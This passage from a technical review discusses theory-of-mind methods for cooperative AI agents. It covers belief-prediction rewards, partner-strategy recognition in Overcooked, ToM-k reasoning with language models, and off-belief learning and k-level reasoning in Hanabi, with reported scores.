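Agents can also be rewarded for predicting beliefs. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a game of deception. Two cooperating agents and an adversary move around two landmarks, one of which is the target. None of them is told which, but the cooperating agents receive a clue based on their distances from the target, while the adversary has to guess by watching them. The cooperating agents aim to stay near the target without revealing which landmark it is.

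Each agent's network contains a layer trained on the true answers to output the agent's beliefs, such as which landmark is the target. The rest of the network's information reaches the policy by a separate route. A penalty discourages that route from carrying information about the same facts, so that the policy has to rely on the belief layer for them.

Agents also predict each other's stated beliefs. Oguntola and colleagues call this second-order prediction because they number an agent's beliefs about the world from one; in the terminology used here it is first-order. Their reward is

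$$r=r_{\text{task}}-\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}L\big(B_i,\,b^{(i)}\big)$$

Here b⁽ⁱ⁾ is what agent i believes, Bᵢ is the prediction of that belief, L measures the error, K is the number of agents and λ is a weight. The true values of b⁽ⁱ⁾ come directly from the other agents' networks, which is possible only in training. After training, an agent could in principle play with people or with agents of a different design.

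Fuchs and colleagues' bonus rewards Alice when Bob becomes better informed, even if she has misjudged what he thinks, whereas Oguntola and colleagues' bonus rewards her for judging correctly what he thinks, even if he stays wrong. Treating this accuracy as a reward instead of an ordinary training error also affects behaviour, because an agent can increase the reward by watching others more closely or steering towards situations in which their beliefs are easy to predict.

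The cooperating agents averaged 1.889 without explicit beliefs, 2.209 with beliefs about the world, and 2.760 with both those beliefs and the bonus. In the last case, the adversary's average fell from −15.17 to −17.78. When only the adversary had the bonus, it did better and the cooperating agents' average fell to 1.636. With the bonus, the cooperating agents sometimes swapped landmarks, which may have made them harder to predict.

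Oguntola and colleagues call these results preliminary. The results come from five training runs in one small game, using the best settings found. No experiment had agents predict each other's beliefs without being rewarded for it, so the bonus itself may not be what helped. Because the game includes an adversary, some of the gain may come from outwitting it rather than from better coordination between partners.

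### Recognising a partner's strategy

In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) present a system for coordinating with unfamiliar partners. They argue that an agent trained in the common way, with a varied pool of partners, often learns a compromise strategy that works tolerably with everyone.

Their toy example is a game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob gains a point for a correct guess and loses one for a wrong guess, and either player can pass. There are 24 ways to match the signals to the numbers, so over 16 rounds Bob has to work out which code this Alice uses. As the pool of possible partners grew, a single agent trained with all of them fell behind one that identified the partner and switched to a suitable policy.

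For the main tests, Ni and colleagues used the cooking game Overcooked, in which two players prepare and deliver soup. They trained ten pairs of agents with randomly varied rewards, then measured how alike two pairs A and B are:

$$s(A,B)=\frac{J(A_1,B_2)+J(B_1,A_2)}{J(A_1,A_2)+J(B_1,B_2)}$$

The similarity of two pairs is their cross-play score divided by their self-play score. If both pairs average 100 points when partners stay together and 90 when the pairs are mixed, their similarity is 0.9. The program groups similar pairs and trains one specialist policy for each group.

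The agent chooses a specialist during a game by comparing the predictions of several networks. Each network predicts which of 44 intentions a partner has, such as picking up an onion from the pile. One general network is trained on all the partners, and each of the others is trained on a single group. The agent picks the group whose network's predictions best match the general network's on the moves so far. The training labels come from the game's record of what each partner went on to do.

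Ni and colleagues tested the system with ten partners it had not trained with. The system equalled or beat the single all-purpose agent in six of seven kitchens when players could see everything, and in all seven when they could not. Replacing the 44 intentions with 11 or six broader ones, or with the six basic moves of the game, reduced the average score only slightly. A rival method that chose its specialist by updating probabilities from the partner's actions picked the ideal move more often but scored lower overall.

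Ni and colleagues describe the module as theory of mind because it infers intentions. It guesses what the partner is trying to do and uses that guess to decide what kind of partner this is, but it does not infer the partner's beliefs. If a partner fetches an onion because he has not seen that the pot is already full, the module can recognise that he is fetching an onion, but it cannot represent that he is mistaken about the pot.

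## Agents that assume a less sophisticated partner

Ni and colleagues' agent works out which of several known strategies its partner is following. A ToM-k agent doesn't need a set of known strategies, because it assumes that its partner chooses actions the same way it does but reasons one step less deeply. If that assumption is wrong, the team can do worse than if the agent hadn't reasoned about its partner at all.

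### One step deeper than the partner

Mu and colleagues define the recursion for two agents, i and j, that both see the full state of the game, s:

$$\pi_i^{(0)}(s)=\arg\max_a Q(s,a),\qquad \pi_i^{(k)}(s)=\arg\max_a Q\big(s,\hat a_j,a\big),\quad \hat a_j=\pi_j^{(k-1)}(s)\quad(k\ge 1)$$

Here Q is the total reward that an agent expects, and âⱼ is the action it predicts for its partner. A ToM-0 agent acts on the state alone and treats its partner as part of the environment. A ToM-1 agent predicts what a ToM-0 partner would do and picks the best response. A ToM-2 agent predicts the response of a ToM-1 partner, so it must first work out what that partner expects it to do. The levels refer to steps of reasoning about actions, not nested beliefs. Training can also produce such levels, as in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), where each new agent learns a best response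 to the one below it.

Even one step of this reasoning can help a great deal if the prediction is accurate. Walton-Rivers and colleagues tested a Hanabi program that chooses moves by simulating many ways the game could continue. It averaged 5.9 points with a mix of hand-written teammates. A version with a copy of each teammate's program averaged 10.74, because it no longer searched moves that those teammates would never make. Its lead over other programs was clearest with a deliberately reckless teammate that gives random hints and plays any card with at least a 25% chance of success. The pair averaged only 4.82 points, but no other program averaged more than 3.26 with that teammate.

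However, an accurate model of the partner did not make up for the program's other weaknesses. In two-player games the predicting program averaged 8.36, while the best hand-written program averaged 11.91. Walton-Rivers and colleagues attribute the lower score to the random moves it simulated for its own turns. A ToM-k agent has a harder task, because it has no copy of its partner.

### Learning how far to trust a prediction

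De Weerd and colleagues let their agents learn how deeply to reason. A ToM-1 Sender in their Tacit Communication Game has two predictions of where the Receiver will go after a message m, and he combines them according to his confidence c₁ in the first-order one:

$$B_m(l)=c_1\,b_m^{(1)}(l)+(1-c_1)\,b_m^{(0)}(l)$$

Here l is a tile, and each b is a probability that the Receiver will choose it. In the earlier example, the Receiver misread a message and went to tile 6. His zero-order prediction for that message gives tile 6 a probability of 1, and his first-order prediction gives each of the other eight tiles 1/8. With a confidence of 0.5, he gives tile 6 a probability of 1/2 and every other tile 1/16.

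If he repeats the message and she goes to tile 4, his confidence rises to 0.61. If she returns to tile 6, it falls to 0.39. These changes are small because "any tile but 6" is a weak prediction. If he had predicted a single tile, one trial would have moved his confidence to 1 or 0. A ToM-2 agent adds a third prediction in the same way, with its own confidence.

Nguyen and colleagues built a similar rule into reinforcement-learning agents for Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters gain most by hunting a stag together but each can safely catch a hare alone. After every game, an agent adjusts its confidence by a fixed fraction λ:

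$$c\leftarrow(1-\lambda)\,c+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\text{prediction correct}]$$

Agents that updated their beliefs about each other learned to cooperate more readily than agents that did not, especially when both started out unlikely to cooperate. Both kinds also received a penalty for disappointing their partner, so the result does not show what effect the belief updates would have without that penalty.

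### The Tacit Communication Game

In de Weerd and colleagues' game, both tokens start in the middle of a three-by-three grid. After each trial, the players learn only whether both tokens ended in the right place. After a failed trial, the Receiver never finds out where she should have gone. A pair plays until it has succeeded with all 56 combinations of goals, and its score is the number of failed trials.

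The table gives the average number of failures for each pairing. The first figure in each cell is for Senders who prefer the shortest message they expect to work. The second is for Senders who prefer short routes that pass through the Receiver's goal, which is closer to what people do.

| | ToM-0 Receiver | ToM-1 Receiver | ToM-2 Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ToM-0 Sender** | 771 / 776 | 49 / 7 | 290 / 109 |
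| **ToM-1 Sender** | 221 / 225 | 139 / 85 | 108 / 13 |
| **ToM-2 Sender** | 258 / 249 | 52 / 0 | 144 / 0 |

Two ToM-0 players fail about 14 times for each combination of goals, more than three times as often as expected by chance. After the mistake with tile 6, the Sender uses that message only when he wants the Receiver on tile 6. But she has ruled out tile 6 as its meaning, so she will get it wrong the next time too.

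A ToM-1 Receiver avoids this problem. She realises that the Sender saw her go to tile 6 and will now use the message to send her there, so even a failed trial gives the pair an agreed meaning for the message. First-order reasoning helps the Sender less. He can tell that a ToM-0 Receiver will not return to tile 6, but he does not know which of the other eight tiles she will try, and the pair performs at about chance level.

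If both players use first-order reasoning, each corrects for a mistake that the other no longer makes. The Receiver now takes the message to mean tile 6, while the Sender expects her to go to any tile but that one. In the shortest-message version, the best pair is a ToM-0 Sender with a ToM-1 Receiver, and raising either player's order leads to more failures.

Second-order reasoning helps when the Sender's route carries information. Suppose the tiles run from 1 to 9 in rows from the top left, and the Sender must finish on tile 1 and get the Receiver to tile 3. If he moves right, up, left and left from tile 5, he passes through tiles 6, 3 and 2. A ToM-1 Receiver rules out tile 2, because he could have visited it by the shorter route of up and left, but she cannot choose between 3 and 6. A ToM-2 Sender foresees this and moves up, right, left and left instead. She can interpret that route only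 as tile 3, even if she has never seen it before.

This is how some pairs in the table never fail. But their success depends on de Weerd and colleagues having given every agent the same preference for certain routes. The Receiver can interpret the Sender because her model of him includes that preference, so she would misinterpret a stranger who chose routes differently.

### Two agents that both wait

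Mu and colleagues tested agents with fixed orders of theory of mind, built on the open-weight language model Llama-3.3-70B. To create a ToM-1 agent, their program first prompts the model to predict what a ToM-0 partner would do, then includes that prediction in the prompt for the agent's move. The program sets the depth of reasoning, so the experiments do not measure how deeply the model would reason by itself. Each pairing played every task 30 times.

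The simplest task is the game described earlier, in which two agents score only if one chooses A and the other B. It lasts 15 rounds, and each success gives both agents 5 points, so each can earn at most 75. Play begins after a failed round. Suppose Alice and Bob both chose A in that round, and each remembers only the most recent round.

| Alice's order | What she expects of Bob | What she does |
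|---|---|---|
| ToM-0 | She makes no prediction and responds to his last choice, A | Switches to B |
| ToM-1 | He will respond to her A by switching to B | Stays with A |
| ToM-2 | He will expect her to switch, so he will stay with A | Switches to B |

If both are ToM-1 agents, each waits for the other to switch, so neither does, and the next round begins from the same position. Two ToM-0 agents both switch, collide on B, and then both switch back.

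Same-order pairs all scored 0, and pairs whose orders differed by one, which Mu and colleagues call "aligned", all scored 75. A ToM-0 agent and a ToM-2 agent also scored 0 together, because both switch. With only two options, the score depends on whether each agent's order is odd or even. By the same recursion, a ToM-3 agent would stay with A and coordinate perfectly with a ToM-0 partner, although their orders are three apart.

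A pair can succeed even if only one agent has an accurate view of the other. A ToM-1 agent paired with a ToM-2 agent wrongly assumes that its partner is a ToM-0 agent. The pair still succeeds because the ToM-2 agent correctly predicts the ToM-1 agent's behavior and adapts to it.

When agents saw a count of all their partner's past choices instead of only the last one, pairs with adjacent ToM orders still scored 75 points and two ToM-1 agents still scored 0. The other pairs averaged between 12 and 22 points because chance variation in the model's answers occasionally broke the deadlock.

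The pattern also appeared in tasks with more steps. In a navigation game, two agents crossed a small grid to reach separate goals and could not enter the same square or swap places. Pairs with adjacent orders took about 6 moves. Two ToM-0 agents never finished within the limit of 30 moves, and two ToM-1 agents averaged 23, with unfinished games counted as 30. In a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen with a limit of 100 steps, pairs with adjacent orders took 44 to 51 steps on average to make and deliver soup, and the other pairs took 84 to 100. When both cooks headed for the pot, a ToM-0 agent tried to take the same square as its partner, while a ToM-1 agent stopped to let its partner through.

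### Estimating a partner's depth

Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent tries to infer its partner's theory-of-mind order during play. It keeps three models of its partner, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and each predicts the partner's move on every turn. The agent picks one prediction, chooses the best reply to it, and then checks all three against what the partner did.

One version, follow-the-leader, always relies on the imagined partner with the fewest mistakes so far. The other, Hedge, chooses at random but favours those with better records:

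$$w_k\leftarrow w_k\,e^{-\ell_k},\qquad P(k)=\frac{w_k}{\sum_{k'}w_{k'}}$$

Here w is a weight that starts at 1, and ℓ is 1 after a wrong prediction and 0 after a right one. If only the ToM-1 prediction is wrong on the first turn, the probability of relying on it next time falls from 33% to 16%.

Follow-the-leader, with only the last round in memory, scored 75 with ToM-0 and ToM-2 partners and 70 with ToM-1 partners. The 5-point difference is consistent with an agent that starts by assuming a ToM-0 partner and corrects itself after one failed round. Follow-the-leader scored 0 when paired with a copy of itself.

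If ties go to the lowest order, both agents first assume a ToM-0 partner and stay with A. Each sees the other stay, concludes that its partner is a ToM-1 agent, and switches to B. Every imagined partner is now tied at one mistake, so both agents go back to assuming a ToM-0 partner, and the cycle repeats. They fail because, although each agent learns correctly from what it saw, its partner changes in the same way at the same time.

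Hedge averaged 68 with a copy of itself. Its random choices soon lead the two agents to act differently. All three imagined partners then give the same prediction, that the other agent will keep its choice, so the coordination lasts. Mu and colleagues attribute this result to the method's greater ability to explore.

A much simpler agent could flip a coin each round until the choices differ and then keep its choice. It would lose one round on average and score 70, with a copy of itself or with any of the three fixed-order partners. Hedge's 68 is therefore weak evidence that estimating a partner's depth helps. The longer tasks are stronger evidence, because random moves alone would not cook the soup. Two Hedge agents took about 8 moves in the navigation game and 51 steps in the kitchen, close to the results of adjacent fixed orders.

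The advantage was smaller when Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *ToM2Vec* with a smaller language model, Qwen3-8B, in three standard Overcooked kitchens. The adaptive agent averaged 98.9 points, against 94.7 for the model without partner modelling. Asking the model for three answers and taking the most common one gave almost the same score, 98.7, without an explicit model of the partner. An agent that received its partner's actual next action and intention averaged 117.7, so the adaptive agent achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain. Sivakumaran and colleagues reached 106.7 by training the model to predict a compressed form of its partner's reasoning, without estimating the partner's order.

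### Is matching more important than depth?

Mu and colleagues conclude that reasoning about a partner improves coordination only when the two agents' orders of theory of mind are aligned. An earlier paper, *Cognitive Insights and Stable Coalition Matching for Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Shao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), reported that a high level of theory of mind alone may not improve cooperation between language-model agents, and proposed grouping agents whose predictions match their partners' actions.

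A card game described by Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for reasoning exactly one level above a partner. Two players place numbered cards on piles that count up from 1 or down from 100, and neither can see or discuss the other's hand. Skipping several numbers may leave the partner with a card that no longer fits. Each extra level of reasoning makes a player leave more room, but if both are too cautious, their own cards become unplayable. It therefore helps if one player reasons exactly one level above the other.

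Agents that reasoned in this way settled at 83 to 85 out of 100. Agents that adjusted their habits by trial and error learned more slowly but eventually reached 88. In both cases, the agents could stop modelling their partner without any loss of quality once they had found an approach that suited both.

De Weerd and colleagues' results fit the claim less well. A ToM-1 Sender and a ToM-0 Receiver are one order apart, yet they failed 221 times, compared with 139 for two ToM-1 players. Two ToM-2 players never failed when Senders preferred routes through the Receiver's goal. These agents can fall back on lower orders, so two players with the same maximum may in practice reason at different depths. Even so, the number of failures depended heavily on which player reasoned more deeply, which a rule based only on the distance between orders doesn't account for.

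Agents that infer their partners' goals can also benefit when those partners infer goals too. In simulations for *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (2020), the estimated advantage of inferring goals was 60.9 when partners also did so and 26.8 when they did not. These agents learn about a partner by watching what it does, so they do not have to assume that it reasons less deeply than they do.

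Symmetry may cause the trouble in Mu and colleagues' tasks. Two identical agents in identical positions make the same choice, even when they need to make different ones. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents that had to divide some targets between them and choose others together, without communicating. Agents that predicted their teammate's choice were right over 90% of the time when both had to pick the same target, but only about 30% of the time when they had to split up. They could succeed at picking the same target without predicting anything.

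Yuan and colleagues gave each agent a public role, such as Leader or Follower, which it used with the shared scene to work out who should do what. These agents succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% for agents that predicted each other. The labels were not enough by themselves. In tests where every target had to be divided, agents that had labels but no instructions for dividing the work never completed the task at the setting with no randomness. A difference in ToM order also breaks the symmetry between agents, but unlike a public role, it is not visible to partners.

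The pattern in Mu and colleagues' results weakened when they added a third option, C, and made the model's answers more random. The two players still had to choose different options, but now two of the three options were correct replies to any choice by the partner. Two players choosing at random would average 50. With only the last round in memory, a ToM-1 agent playing with a ToM-2 agent scored 46.5, although their orders are adjacent, and a ToM-2 agent playing with a ToM-0 agent scored 66.

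Scores varied widely from run to run. When the ToM-1 and ToM-2 agents swapped seats, which should make no difference, their score rose to 61. Their average over both seatings was 54, still below the 65 of the ToM-0 and ToM-2 pair. When the agents kept counts of all past choices in memory, the ToM-1 and ToM-2 pair scored slightly higher than the ToM-0 and ToM-2 pair, at 63 to 59. With the shorter memory, only the ToM-0 and ToM-1 pair still scored clearly higher than the rest, at about 74.

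This is probably because a third option makes predictions less certain. If Bob has to move away from A, he could go to B or C, and Alice has to guess which. A ToM-2 agent depends on two such guesses. Because Mu and colleagues changed the number of options and the randomness together, their experiment does not show how much each contributed. They take the results as preliminary evidence that matching matters most when few actions are optimal and agents reliably choose them.

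### A trained partner classed as ToM-0

Mu and colleagues also paired the adaptive agent with partners that were not language models. One was an Overcooked agent produced by population-based training, a standard reinforcement-learning method in which a group of agents learn together. The follow-the-leader version of the adaptive agent gave average weights of 0.80 to ToM-0, 0.05 to ToM-1 and 0.16 to ToM-2, while the Hedge version gave 0.55, 0.09 and 0.36. Mu and colleagues infer that, from the adaptive agent's perspective, the trained agent shows no genuine theory of mind.

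The weights show that the trained agent seldom moved like a ToM-1 agent, which stops to let its partner pass. They distinguish ToM-0 from ToM-2 less reliably, because those two orders often lead to the same move. The adaptive agent also has no category for a partner that fits none of its three models. Each model predicts what Llama would do at that order, so the adaptive agent can only assign a cook with different habits to the closest model.

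ToM-0 behaviour is also unreliable evidence of what an agent represents. An agent trained with partners who usually gave way at the pot would learn to walk straight ahead, and its moves would look like those of a ToM-0 agent even if its network predicted that the partner would stop. Both cooks could also see the whole kitchen, so the partner had no missing information about it for the trained agent to track. The test therefore could not have detected the kind of first-order belief that Alice needs when Bob does not know he holds the red 5.

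## Off-belief learning and training by levels

A ToM-k agent assumes its partner reasons one step less deeply than it does, and applies this assumption to all of the partner's actions, past and future. In off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, the agent interprets past actions as if a simple, fixed policy had produced them, but plans as if everyone will play well from now on.

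### How the method works

Training one level takes four steps.

1. Choose a fixed policy, π₀. At the start this is usually one that picks legal actions at random.
2. Work out which hidden cards would be likely if π₀ had chosen every action so far.
3. Calculate the value of each possible action by averaging over those cards, assuming that all players will follow the new policy, π₁, from then on.
4. Adjust π₁ so that it favours the actions with the highest values.

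The result is level 1. For level 2, π₁ takes the place of π₀ and the steps begin again. In slightly simplified notation, the value in step 3 is

$$Q(a\mid\tau^i)=\sum_{\tau}B_{\pi_0}(\tau\mid\tau^i)\,\big[R(\tau,a)+V^{\pi_1}(\tau,a)\big]$$

Here τⁱ is what player i has seen, τ is a possible full history of the game, and B is the belief that would be correct if π₀ had produced the past actions. R is the immediate reward for action a, and V is the expected later reward if everyone then follows π₁. The new policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where a low "temperature" T makes it almost always pick the action with the highest Q.

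Hanabi has too many possible hands for an exact calculation, so Hu and colleagues train a network, the belief model, on games played by π₀ to predict a player's hand one card at a time. To train the policy, the program draws a hand from the belief model on each turn, tries the agent's action in a copy of the game with that hand, lets the partner respond, and updates the policy using the rewards from this imagined transition. Meanwhile the real game continues under π₁, so the agent practises in situations that competent players reach.

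The four-card game (a deck of 1, 1, 2 and 3, with only the 1s playable) shows why this prevents conventions. Suppose Bob holds the 2 and usually stays silent when Alice holds the 3. If Alice learned from real results, she would find that plays after a silence usually fail. But with a belief model trained on a Bob who acts at random, she holds a 1 in two-thirds of the imagined hands. Her imagined plays succeed at that rate however Bob behaves in the real games, so she never learns to read his silence.

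Fuchs and colleagues gave their agent the counted probabilities as an input. Hu and colleagues point out that such an agent would still develop conventions in self-play, because its rewards would come from games in which its partner's habits carry information.

The belief model can be inaccurate at level 1, because it learns from random players who score almost nothing but has to estimate hands in games that reach 20 points. In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues tested this in a harder version of Hanabi with two lives and no check for impossible hands. The model produced a possible hand on only about 83% of turns. When they also trained it on situations from the new policy's games, the figure rose above 99.5%, and the average cross-play score at level 1 rose from 16.71 to 21.15.

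### Why each level has one answer

In ordinary self-play, what a hint means and when players give it depend on each other. Many combinations of the two are self-consistent, and each training run may settle on a different one. Off-belief learning removes this circular dependence because π₀ fixes the meaning of past actions in advance.

The proof works backwards from the end of the game. The value of the last move depends only on the rules and on a belief that π₀ has already determined, which determines how the policy makes the last move. The value of the move before it depends on the same kind of belief and on the last move, so the policy for that move is determined too, and so on back to the start. Two teams that use the same π₀ and the same temperature should therefore arrive at the same policy without any contact.

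The argument requires players to take turns. If they choose simultaneously, Hu and colleagues impose an artificial order and hide the first choice until both players have chosen. The result is still unique but may be poor. In the lever game, the second player would assume that the first had picked one of the ten levers at random. Each 1-point lever would then be worth 0.1 points on average and the 0.9-point lever 0.09, so at a low temperature the second player would choose among the nine 1-point levers. The first player's best response is to do the same, and the pair averages 0.11 points, compared with 0.9 under Other-Play. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) groups the two methods together because both suppress arbitrary conventions, but they can lead to very different choices, as they do in this game.

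### One hint at two levels

Suppose the green stack has reached 2, the other stacks are empty, and Alice holds a green 3. The only green cards or 3s she can see are on the table. Bob points out her one green card.

At level 1, Alice treats the hint as if a random player had given it. Eight green cards are unaccounted for, and two of them are 3s, so she puts the probability that her card is playable at 1/4 and normally waits. Bob has learned with partners who read hints this way, so he can expect to need another hint, "3", before she plays. He has reason to name the colour first, because "3" alone would leave ten possible cards, of which only two are playable. Hu and colleagues found that their level-1 agents order hints this way, starting with the one that gives the partner the better odds of holding a playable card.

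At level 2, Alice reads the same hint as the choice of a level-1 player. Suppose such a player would name green 60% of the time if her card were the 3, and 10% of the time if it were any other green card. Her probability becomes

$$\frac{\tfrac14\times0.6}{\tfrac14\times0.6+\tfrac34\times0.1}=\frac23$$

She may now risk playing the card. Bob can expect this, so he may need only one hint token. He also has a new reason not to point out an unplayable green card, since Alice might play it. If he now names green 80% of the time for the 3 and 5% of the time for other green cards, a level-3 partner would be 84% sure that the card is the 3. This convention grew out of the hint's literal meaning, and another team should develop the same one.

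### Is level 1 a case of first-order belief?

A level-1 agent learns from its partner's actions only what the rules reveal, so it interprets hints without attributing any intention to the person who gave them. But it chooses its own hints for a partner who will use them. Hu and colleagues demonstrate this in a small game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob tries to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess, for 0.5 points.

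Agents trained by self-play used the light, earning 10 points when their codes happened to match and losing 10 when they didn't. The level-1 agents removed the barrier and earned 5 points with any partner trained the same way. The light was useless to them because Bob would treat it as random and decline to guess. Cui and colleagues write that a level-1 agent has no incentive to communicate private information. That is true of signals such as the light, whose meaning depends on an agreement, but the level-1 Alice in this game gives up 5 points to show Bob what she knows.

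Alice's choice depends on what Bob doesn't know and on what he will do once he knows it. The training program handles this much as Fuchs and colleagues' agent reconstructs a partner's view. In Hanabi, it constructs a hypothetical hand for Alice, works out what Bob would see if she held it, and computes his policy's response. The result depends on Bob's beliefs, which at level 1 come only from counting cards. Fuchs and colleagues' method would suit this Bob well, because it counts cards from the partner's seat and ignores conventions.

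However, the agent uses the belief model and the imagined hands only during training, and afterwards keeps just a value for each action. Alice's network might represent what Bob believes, or it might have learned from the public record that certain hints tend to lead to points. Level 1 therefore doesn't amount to first-order belief as defined here, though it can produce the hints that a player with such a belief would choose.

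Level 2 adds an assumption about why the partner acted. In the green example, this changes what Alice concludes about her own card, which is still part of her zero-order belief. A higher training level therefore doesn't take the agent from zero-order to first-order belief. An agent at level 1 must already consider what its partner can do with a hint, and much of the extra reasoning at level 4 still goes toward identifying the agent's own cards.

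### K-level reasoning

*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* uses the older idea that each agent learns a best response to the agent one level below. Like off-belief learning, it starts from a random player. The two methods differ most clearly in how their agents treat hints. In k-level reasoning, a level-1 agent expects its partner to keep acting at random, so it has no reason to choose hints carefully.

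| Agent | Reads a hint as coming from | Gives a hint to |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief level 1 | A random player | An equal, who will read it literally |
| Off-belief level 2 | An off-belief level-1 player | An equal, who will read it as a level-1 player's choice |
| K-level 1 | A random player | A random player, who will ignore it |
| K-level 2 | A k-level-1 player, who had little reason to choose it well | A k-level-1 player, who will read it literally |
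| K-level 3 | A k-level-2 player, who chose it for a literal reader | A k-level-2 player |

In k-level reasoning, an agent can therefore learn to give useful hints only after the level below has learned to use them, and to read more into hints only after the level below has learned to give them well. This fits the average self-play scores, which rose from 3.95 at level 1 to 14.97 at level 2 and 20.00 at level 3 in the better of two training schemes. Off-belief learning reached 20.92 at level 1. In the cat-and-dog game, level-1 agents trained as best responses to a random player ended the game for 1 point, since a random Bob would ignore whatever they showed him.

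The two training schemes differ in when each level learns. In sequential training, each level trains for 24 hours and is then frozen before the next one starts. Synchronous training saves time by training all five levels at once for 24 hours, and each level regularly receives an updated copy of its partner.

A sequential level-5 agent averaged 22.77 points with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. It lost all three lives in 0.4% of games with its training partner and about 20% with the others, though this varied greatly between runs. Synchronous agents averaged 23.47 and 23.16 in the same two pairings, and their loss rate stayed below 1%. The next level can learn to exploit a frozen partner's fixed quirks. A partner that is still learning keeps changing, and its actions reveal less about the hidden cards, so the agent has to rely more on grounded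 information.

The final version adds another agent, which trains alongside the five levels as a best response to all of them, mostly the top two. This agent plays in the tests instead of level 5. Because it has trained with several kinds of partner, it can adjust to its current partner during a game.

### Scores in Hanabi

The table gives the two papers' average scores in two-player Hanabi. Clone Bot is a network trained to imitate people's moves in more than 200,000 games from a public website.

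| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
| K-level 5, sequential | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| K-level 5, synchronous | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| Synchronous, with final best response | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

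The level-1 result shows that a team can score almost 21 in Hanabi without conventions. Three further levels added only about three points, which suggests that conventions contribute comparatively little. The small gaps between self-play and cross-play scores support the uniqueness argument. By contrast, agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play, though their networks had a different design.

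*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* reports a record score of 16.59 with Clone Bot, compared with 16.00 for off-belief learning. The 16.00 comes from the conference version of Hu and colleagues' paper. A later version gives 16.76, which puts off-belief learning slightly ahead, but by less than the margin of error. K-level reasoning has the practical advantage of not needing a simulator that can continue a game from an imagined hand.

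Higher levels did not improve scores with every partner. Rank Bot, an Other-Play agent that usually signals a playable card by naming its rank, averaged 15.99 points with off-belief level 2 but 14.46 with level 4. Scores with Color Bot, which tends to name colours, rose from 18.74 to 21.78 over the same levels. Each level builds on the conventions of the one below, which helps only if the partner uses similar conventions.

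Off-belief learning did better with a stronger imitation of human players. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 101,096 two-player games between people, then used reinforcement learning to reduce their errors while keeping their style. Off-belief level 4, which used no human games, averaged 21.04 with these partners. The best agent that learned from the 1,858 human games available to challenge entrants averaged 19.41, and one trained with the full dataset averaged 22.59. These partners are still stand-ins for people, and Dizdarević and colleagues say that tests with people are needed to validate them.

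Cui and colleagues later raised off-belief learning's cross-play average to 24.30 by training both the policy and the belief model on a wider range of games. Without those changes, their agents performed best at level 3 and declined slightly at levels 4 and 5. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simpler method has since outperformed the original off-belief learning in Hanabi cross-play.

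### Does a level describe the agent or its training?

The "2" in "level-2 agent" arguably describes only how the agent was trained, so it may not show that the agent believes its partner is at level 1.

Games without hidden information support the sceptic, because they show that an agent's level doesn't always measure how deeply it thinks. If players take turns and see everything, they can't learn anything hidden from past actions, so off-belief learning finds the best policy at level 1. Hu and colleagues note that a cognitive hierarchy generally needs as many levels as the game has moves, because each new level corrects only one more step of bad play. Two agents could therefore behave identically even though one is at level 1 of off-belief learning and the other is at level 10 of a cognitive hierarchy.

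A level-1 agent also does not have to believe that its partner acts at random. Hu and colleagues prove that any starting policy that ignores private information leads to the same grounded beliefs. In theory, a π₀ that chose its actions by the number of hint tokens left would work just as well. Under any such policy, actions carry no information about the hidden cards, and the level-1 agent's behaviour reflects only that.

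Still, an agent's level predicts some of its behaviour. Level-1 agents knew both the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. They knew only the rank of roughly another 28%, and in the cases Hu and colleagues inspected, the card was safe whatever its colour. Level-1 agents also took some blind risks late in the game if they had lives to spare. At higher levels, agents played fewer fully known cards and relied more on what their partner's choice of hint implied, with level 4 coming closest to Clone Bot in this respect. Separate training runs produced nearly the same results at each level, so these changes are unlikely to be accidents of one run.

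This is good evidence that the agents use different information at different levels, but weaker evidence that they represent a partner's reasons. A level-2 agent could respond correctly to the order of Bob's hints because that order was correlated with playable cards in the belief model's training games. The test suggested earlier, in which Alice learns that something blocked Bob's view of her card, could distinguish these explanations, but neither paper reports such a test.

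## Whether trained agents form such beliefs without being told to

Training might give an agent first-order beliefs even if nobody builds them in. One argument that it does goes as follows:

1. To coordinate well with an unfamiliar partner, an agent must act on what that partner knows.
2. To act on what a partner knows, an agent must represent the partner's beliefs.
3. Some trained agents coordinate well with unfamiliar partners.
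4. Those agents therefore represent their partners' beliefs.

In Hanabi, coordinating with a stranger often depends on what the stranger knows, though in the lever game it did not. It is less certain that an agent that acts on its partner's knowledge also represents the partner's beliefs, because a fixed rule can produce the same actions as long as the partner's habits stay the same.

### Compatible partners from a bonus for randomness

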